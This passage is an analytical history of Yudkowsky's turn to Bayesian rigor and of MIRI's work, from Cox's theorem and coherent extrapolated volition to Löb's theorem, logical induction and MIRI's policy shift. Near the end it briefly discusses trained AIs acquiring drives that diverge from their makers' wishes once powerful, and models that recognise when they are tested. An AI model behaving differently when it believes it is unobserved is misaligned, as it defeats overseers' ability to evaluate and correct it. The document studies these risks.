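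Van Horn gives a better answer, which is that a logic is meant to work everywhere. We would think little of rules of deduction that had to be rewritten for each new subject. Even in a small domain, what you know can vary continuously. For example, the plausibility that an atom will decay this hour depends on the half-life you measure, which could have almost any value. Halpern had already shown that the theorem holds for a single system of belief that covers a large enough family of finite domains, and he acknowledged that this suits the outlook of Cox and Jaynes. It also suits an AI that is supposed to reason about everything. Van Horn's later derivation, in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), has no such requirement about gaps and assumes only that the new system preserves certain features of ordinary logic.

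Yudkowsky's phrase for the rules, "inviolable on pain of paradox", is therefore a fair but somewhat exaggerated summary. Halpern's twelve-case believer violates them without running into a paradox. Other people reject the first requirement and use two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a statement and one for how far it supports the opposite. Terenin and Draper, in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), noted that no proof at the time covered both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces that some modern statistics needs. A commenter named Larry D'Anna, who found Jaynes's first two chapters "absolutely, wretchedly awful", complained that no version of the theorem he knew came close to Yudkowsky's description. That is too harsh on the theorem, though Jaynes does skip the step that Halpern later picked out.

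### The higher standard

Yudkowsky drew a lesson from Jaynes about AI design. Jaynes had found *the* answer where others had *an* answer, and each of Yudkowsky's own designs had been only *an* answer. So had the plans for Friendly AI that other would-be builders offered him, which they often made up on the spot. No two plans agreed, which reminded him of frequentist methods. When the would-be builders said they didn't see why a plan would fail, they were reporting their own ignorance. Yudkowsky realised that he had been judging his own ideas in the same way.

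He took his new rule from a passage in Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Farthest Shore*, which advises doing only what you must do and cannot do in any other way. He would accept a design for a Friendly AI only if he understood the problem deeply enough to see that there was no other way to do it. None of his theories met this standard or was heading towards it. He "called a full stop", threw them all out, and began to study probability and decision theory.

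He found that the standard could also save work. Before reading the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Yudkowsky had thought about nonmonotonic logics, which allow a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion on learning more. For example, a reasoner might conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Researchers had devised many special rules for such cases. Probability theory needs none, because "birds usually fly" and "penguins don't" are two conditional probabilities. Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* persuaded Yudkowsky that someone who didn't know this could waste a career on special cases. He adds that being precise is different from being formal, because anyone can invent a new logic and apply it to a problem.

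The step from Jaynes to AI is an analogy, and much weaker than Cox's theorem. Cox started from requirements that fit on a page and showed that only one set of rules satisfies them. Nobody had written down such requirements for a Friendly AI, so no design could be proved correct from them. The theorem also doesn't help with goals, since two AIs could reason flawlessly while one protected people and the other killed them.

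It doesn't even settle what an AI should believe at the start. Van Horn discusses a case from the statistician Glenn Shafer. Suppose you know nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius. You might give life and no life a probability of 1/2 each. But you could also list three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets), which would give life a probability of 1/3. Van Horn replies that the two lists express different knowledge, since the second includes the fact that life needs planets. That removes the contradiction, but Van Horn grants that Bayesians have many ways of representing ignorance and don't agree on which is right. Jaynes's method sometimes gives several answers and sometimes gives none.

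A milder version of the standard, that a designer should be able to state exactly what an AI has to do and show why the design does it, is easier to defend. By analogy, a calculator must give the one correct answer to seven times eight, but engineers can build it in countless ways. Yudkowsky asked for more when he wrote that he must see he "could not do it in any other way".

### Does anyone work like this?

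Under the post, a commenter named Phil asked for ten or twenty examples of scientists who had succeeded by following Le Guin's maxim. Phil had just given a talk on a method for predicting what newly sequenced genes do. Its inventors had replaced an exact probability with a simpler one, because the exact one was too hard to compute and they thought two of the variables were unrelated. Phil argued that an answer you can compute is more useful than a better one that is too hard to compute.

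The history of probability supports Phil. According to Jaynes, Bernoulli and Laplace already had the right rules in the eighteenth century, but Cox didn't prove them unique until 1946. Under the higher standard, Laplace should have put them aside. Jaynes also warns that Bayesian methods apply only once a problem has left its "exploratory phase" and has a definite model and set of hypotheses. Some scientific problems, he says, never get that far. Friendly AI in 2002 was certainly still in the exploratory phase.

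Another commenter, Ben, answered Phil with what he called a favourite saying of Yudkowsky's, that in this field "a single misstep kills you dead". Science as a whole can wait for lucky accidents, but someone who has to survive many dependent steps cannot. Steam engines illustrate both sides. Engineers built them for a century before Sadi Carnot explained the limits on their efficiency in 1824, and they learned a good deal from boilers that burst. They could do so because the explosions killed only people nearby, and others were able to build better boilers.

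So the disagreement is largely about whether we could survive failures in building AI. A commenter named David thought we might, and suggested building an AI only as intelligent as a human, teaching it morality, and then examining how it represented what it had learned. Others replied that humans are dangerous enough, and that holding an AI at that level was like aiming a superweapon at the world with the safety catch on. If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious mistake is the last, then ordinary engineering is reckless here. But that would show only that we need the higher standard, not that anyone can meet it. If nobody can, the rule amounts to never building AI.

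### Ngo's objection

Yudkowsky briefly mentions that, as part of the enlightenment, he had also begun to see "Bayes-structure" in thinking itself. On this view, Bayesian probability explains why any method a mind uses succeeds when it does and fails when it doesn't. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who would later defend Yudkowsky's value as a thinker, criticized this use of the theory in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He objected to the belief that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a good model for thinking about humans or AGI, not to Bayesian statistics.

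Ngo asks us to imagine a machine that is a gigantic table listing the best action for every situation it could meet in the next million years. It would behave like a superintelligence, but studying it would teach us little about intelligence, because it does no thinking. Ngo makes much the same point about the ideal Bayesian, which has to consider every way the universe could be and work out how each would unfold. Real reasoners can't do anything like this, so they must reason in some other way.

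The post illustrates this with a practical dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, to calculate her beliefs to many decimal places, and to stop making predictions in advance, since an ideal reasoner gains nothing by it. Each time, Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, tells her to use common sense instead. Ngo concludes that the sound reasoning came from common sense all along, and that good habits such as starting from base rates don't depend on the theory.

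One reader defended the ideal by comparing it to Carnot's ideal engine, saying that writing thermodynamic equations on a car won't make it more efficient, but you would expect its designer to know them. Another sarcastically proposed that we also give up thermodynamics and the standard analysis of algorithms, since they too describe limits that nothing real reaches. Someone replied that such limits sometimes mislead, because the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in theory are useless in practice. They concluded that each ideal has to be shown to be useful in each new field.

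The evidence on that question in the thread is anecdotal. One programmer was reading old spell-checking code at a large company and realised that it multiplied a prior by the evidence. Two exponents in the formula differed, with no justification in Bayes's rule. Looking into this, the programmer found that the team had been testing the program partly on its own training data. They fixed this, and the spell-checker improved. However, someone who had spent a decade as a data journalist reported that explicit Bayesian calculation was very rarely useful. Ngo conceded that the post had failed to rebut one of the Yudkowsky quotations in it, and replaced that quotation but kept the main argument.

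In the spell-checker example, the programmer used a law to work out where to look for a fault in an existing program. Inventing something is harder. As another commenter observed, Bayes's rule is a method for weighing hypotheses and includes no formula for coming up with new ones. In 2002 Yudkowsky had no working design to correct. Reading Jaynes could help him see that his ideas were vague, but he had to find better ones elsewhere.

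### What came first?

The title credits Bayes with most of the change, but Yudkowsky's own chronology makes that doubtful. He isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he realised, in late 2002, that his plans could have killed everyone. He says he remembers why things happened to him much better than when. But a cause has to come before its effect, so if he doesn't remember the order, he can't be certain of the reasons either.

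Other people's memories help only a little. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky mentions that people who were present had already corrected him once. A commenter on that post who remembers the period puts the change about a year earlier, and recalls intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, "in late 2000 or early 2001". The finished version is from June 2001, so that memory is a little off too, unless it concerns a draft. The commenter also seems to be remembering when Yudkowsky started to take Friendliness seriously. The idea of an optimization process came later, if Yudkowsky is right that it followed Gilliam's criticism of a chapter whose draft he announced in April 2002.

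The person who gave Yudkowsky the psychology book also commented that in 2002 and 2003 Yudkowsky used to joke that nothing offline was worth reading. The post describes the psychology book before Jaynes, which hints that Yudkowsky read Jaynes in 2002 or later. The publication date of Jaynes's book doesn't narrow this down. The finished book has a foreword from May 2002, but Halpern cited a draft as available on the web in 1996, so even a reader who avoided paper could have found it years earlier.

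Whichever came first, the two discoveries play different roles in the posts. The idea of optimization let Yudkowsky see what his old design would have done, and he could have seen that without reading Jaynes. Jaynes gave him an example of what it looks like to understand a subject properly, which set a standard for his later work. Only his decision to stop has two explanations. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* attributes it to the danger, and *My Bayesian Enlightenment* to the standard. The danger would have been reason enough to stop, but knowing about it would not have helped him decide what to study.

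## How did the change affect the work on Friendly AI, and how did that work fare?

In 2003 the Singularity Institute cancelled Flare, the programming language meant for its AI, and Yudkowsky published the tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*. On 30 April he wrote to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and related subjects, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on human rationality.

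The evidence that all of this came from Jaynes and the realisation of late 2002 is uneven. The only explanation for Flare is second-hand. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article, says the effort lapsed as the institute concentrated on Friendly AI. That fits, though the institute had expected to start programming without Flare anyway. The tutorial shows what interested Yudkowsky, but little of why it did. The search for programmers is also a slightly odd step for someone who had just decided he wasn't ready to program.

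The institute's first bulletin, from May 2004, is better evidence. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, announced a policy of starting no project that could threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. The institute, which in 2001 had been waiting mainly for money, was now also waiting for a theory. When a reader asked in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* how much Yudkowsky's past failures affected his confidence, he replied that they had changed the standard he held AI ideas to and had "prevented me from writing code as yet".

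The bulletin fits less well with Yudkowsky's claim to have thrown out all his old theories. Emerson called the framework for the AI "close to completion" and said it derived from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the 2002 chapter whose humanlike design Yudkowsky later criticised. Only the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The institute had two confirmed members of its programming team and was looking for more. Emerson was also raising money, including $10,000 for Yudkowsky's subsistence salary, and so had a reason to sound hopeful. Still, the break seems to have changed the institute's views on safety more than its views on intelligence, since it thought it nearly knew how to make an AI but no longer thought it knew how to make one safe.

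### A new answer to what an AI should want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky replaced the part of his earlier theory that defined a Friendly AI's goal. He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as people's wishes would then agree.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't give him what he wants, so a helper who knows where the diamond is should go by what Fred would choose if he knew too. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to changes in character. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, his extrapolated wishes may not include killing Steve.

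The further the AI extrapolates, the more easily it can go wrong, so Yudkowsky added some safeguards. The AI would need much wider agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

The new proposal responds to a weakness in *Creating Friendly AI*, which handled programmers' mistakes about facts well but their mistakes about goals less well. Programmers no longer have to specify the right goals, but they do have to specify the right procedure for finding them, including how to distinguish growing wiser from merely changing. Yudkowsky admitted that his measures of how far an extrapolation could be trusted were ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant, so by the higher standard the proposal was still one possible answer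 rather than the uniquely correct one.

He also thought the hard part of the remaining work was designing a framework for the AI's goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. He considered keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but the institute's mathematicians went on to work on that problem for years.

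### Writing for recruits

From 2006 to 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts about reasoning, which he later edited into *Rationality*. In 2011 he told the mathematician John Baez that, after several years of failing to get other people involved, he had decided to go back and teach the basics they needed to follow the arguments for Friendly AI. He thought it was working, since the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people after he began.

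The institute also thought the writing helped it recruit. In its account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, it called the blog Less Wrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first found the institute there. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna Salamon offered fellows room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. The institute was judging its own success, but the link between the writing and recruitment is well documented, because Yudkowsky had described the plan in April 2003, years before he carried it out.

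In 2003 Yudkowsky wanted to recruit programmers. By the time of *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, the institute wanted young people who could "invent new math", and it counted his Harry Potter fan fiction among the ways to reach them. One would expect this change in an organisation that had put off coding until it had a theory.

### Theory first?

The institute didn't apply the higher standard to everything it supported. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, co-editor of the book containing Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, its director of research. In 2008 it gave a grant to found OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build an AGI. The project started from code and designs that Goertzel's company Novamente had developed since 2001, and Google paid eleven interns to work on it that summer. OpenCog had no finished theory of Friendliness, and anyone could copy its code.

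OpenCog was probably nowhere near dangerous, but Yudkowsky had refused to excuse his own early plans on those grounds. He may not have made the decision, and the institute's leaders evidently didn't all share his view. Goertzel wrote in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that same year that working out theory before writing code was ordinary theoretical research, and he doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. The institute later played down OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

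Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made a stronger objection under the same post. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would "probably miss some important things". He added that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so someone else would build that AGI first.

Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI and AGI can't be separated in this way. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research that excludes unstable designs, and wrote that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He also argued that being in a hurry doesn't make the problem any easier, comparing it to a sheer blank wall.

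Legg thought this made matters worse, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If another team built AGI first, the group's work was unlikely to affect anyone's future. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if that meant a machine that would "only probably kill us" instead of one that almost certainly would. A commenter called Vladimir replied that a plan with a 1% chance of success should go ahead if doom was otherwise 99.9% certain. He thereby conceded Legg's principle, because a 1% chance is ten times better than 0.1%. The remaining dispute was over how much waiting would improve the odds and whether anyone else would also wait.

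Legg was right about the race, since other groups, including his own company, built highly capable AI long before anyone had a theory of Friendliness. But Yudkowsky's answer was about what it takes to succeed, so the other groups' speed doesn't refute it.

In 2011 Yudkowsky still hoped, as he had in 2000, that a small group would be the first to build the decisive AI. He told Baez that he meant to write his rationality book, spend at least a year studying mathematics, work out a decision theory for AIs that modify themselves, and then build the AI and run it. This plan is consistent with the higher standard because it puts the theory before the machine. He acknowledged that it might be an idealistic dream, and said he knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard.

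Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised this ambition in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in May 2012. He argued that an AGI set to maximise a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous even if its designers believed in their theory, because they could have made a mistake and would have no experience of such systems to check the theory against. He suggested that people might instead build "tool" AIs, which work out answers and leave humans to act on them. He also doubted that the institute had shown the unusual competence its mission required.

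The first point follows from Yudkowsky's own premise. If a single misstep is fatal, it is frightening to rely on a long chain of new mathematics by a few people. The suggestion about tools has held up less well, because companies have found it useful to let their models act and now sell them as agents. Yudkowsky welcomed the criticism as only the second informed critique of the institute he had seen. GiveWell didn't recommend the institute. In 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematics.

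### Why a machine can't simply trust itself

Yudkowsky had explained the central problem to Baez with a thought experiment. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. In the same way, an AI that can rewrite itself should avoid any change that would alter its goals, because it judges the change by the goals it has now. If that were reliable, designers who got the goals right once could expect them to stay right. But Yudkowsky couldn't turn the argument into mathematics, partly because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

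Take a formal system T that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem says:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The formula in brackets expresses T's trust in itself about P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

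1. Suppose T proves that if □P, then P.
2. Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then assuming that P is false leads to no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

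Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove in the formal system T that the action is safe, and it considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. The old version can't foresee every situation the new one will meet, so it can't check each future action in advance and needs a general guarantee. It can prove that the new version will take an action only if T proves the action safe, but to conclude that the action really is safe, it has to trust T. By Löb's theorem, T supports that trust only for actions it can already prove safe. If T supported it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the deadly ones. An AI this strict would therefore refuse to build even a copy of itself.

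An easy way around the problem is to give the first AI a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system. Each generation therefore reasons with a weaker system than the one before, although a seed AI is meant to improve itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, from 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its own code the AI may rewrite, which may be sensible engineering but gives up much of the original idea.

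It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Programmers often prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method can decide such questions for all programs. People trust their future selves without any proof. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem is about proof, while an AI might need only a high probability.

Yudkowsky got stuck on a problem about certainty because Jaynes's rules, which he had taken as law, did not cover the case he most needed. The rules give equivalent statements the same probability, so an ideal reasoner is never unsure of a theorem. But a real AI trying to predict what its successor's code will do is unsure about statements of that kind.

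### What the mathematics achieved

MIRI's best-known result fills part of this gap. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities the longer it runs. It works like a betting market in which the prices are the probabilities. The procedure sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any lasting pattern in its mistakes would let some trader make such profits.

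A logical inductor trusts itself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system. If it is given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, the probability it assigns now is roughly at least 95%, even if it would otherwise consider the statement unlikely today. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), it doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction.

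The inductor generally relies on its future self's probabilities, but it can still recognize when one is bound to be wrong. An example is the sentence "My future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5." The sentence is true if that future probability is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so the future probability is always too low or too high. The inductor's own probability for the sentence settles very close to 0.5. Given that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor correctly treats the sentence as almost certainly false. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence about 0.5.

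This was real progress on self-trust, but the procedure is far too slow to run on problems of any interest, and it concerns beliefs, whereas Gandhi's pill is a question about decisions. By June 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor had posted *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, which is listed on LessWrong's *tiling agents* index page. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a review of the whole field for MIRI, is an informal survey of obstacles, including how an agent can reason about itself as a physical part of the world it acts on.

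Work on the obstacle has continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two that don't. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, the case that Armstrong's remark had left open. More than twenty years after Yudkowsky called the problem relatively straightforward, researchers had the beginnings of a solution for idealised agents. This partly vindicates the higher standard, since only the attempt to be exact showed how hard the problem was. The theory is also taking much longer than the institute expected when it began hiring programmers in 2004.

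### From mathematics to policy

MIRI had largely given up hope of finishing the work on Friendly AI in time when it published its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. It explained that research on aligning AI with human interests, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a catastrophically dangerous system. MIRI would therefore put policy and communication first and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

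In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In May 2024 MIRI made it the main aim of its communications to persuade the major powers to stop developing frontier AI. The team that worked on the mathematical foundations, including Garrabrant, left in June to continue independently, and in August Demski announced his departure.

MIRI kept the higher standard, but it stopped expecting anyone to meet it soon and asked governments to make everyone wait. In 2002 Yudkowsky had applied the rule to his own project, and the rest of the world lost nothing when he stopped. He now wanted to apply it to an industry worth trillions of dollars.

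Yudkowsky set out the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They object mainly that companies grow modern AIs instead of designing them. Engineers choose a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody knows what most of those numbers do. This approach falls far short of the higher standard, since the engineers often can't explain why their systems work at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to behave well may acquire drives that match its makers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more power. They call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

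### AI without the understanding

The highly capable models of 2026 were built without the understanding Yudkowsky demanded in the post. Their makers had no complete theory of intelligence and no proof that the models' goals would stay fixed, let alone a design they knew to be the only possible one. They relied on large networks, enormous amounts of data and computing power, and much trial and error.

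One reading is that the standard was unnecessary. Companies have released successive generations of models, found faults and corrected many of them without needing Löb's theorem, much as engineers did with steam engines.

The other reading is that the warning about safety still stands. Yudkowsky did tell Baez that nobody could make a computer do what human intelligence does, because modern science didn't understand how it works, and today's models are evidence against that claim. But in 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had listed ways to build an AI that would wipe out humanity. One was to find "a few things that work (not necessarily understanding why they work)" and put them together. Another was to use brute force as computing power grew. He thought more computing power "helps not at all" with making an AI Friendly. On this view, he feared the kind of success that present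 methods have had at producing intelligence, and the good behaviour so far comes from systems that people can still correct.

Testing can't easily settle the matter, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about what a model would do if it were sure it wasn't being tested, and weaker still about a system too powerful to correct.
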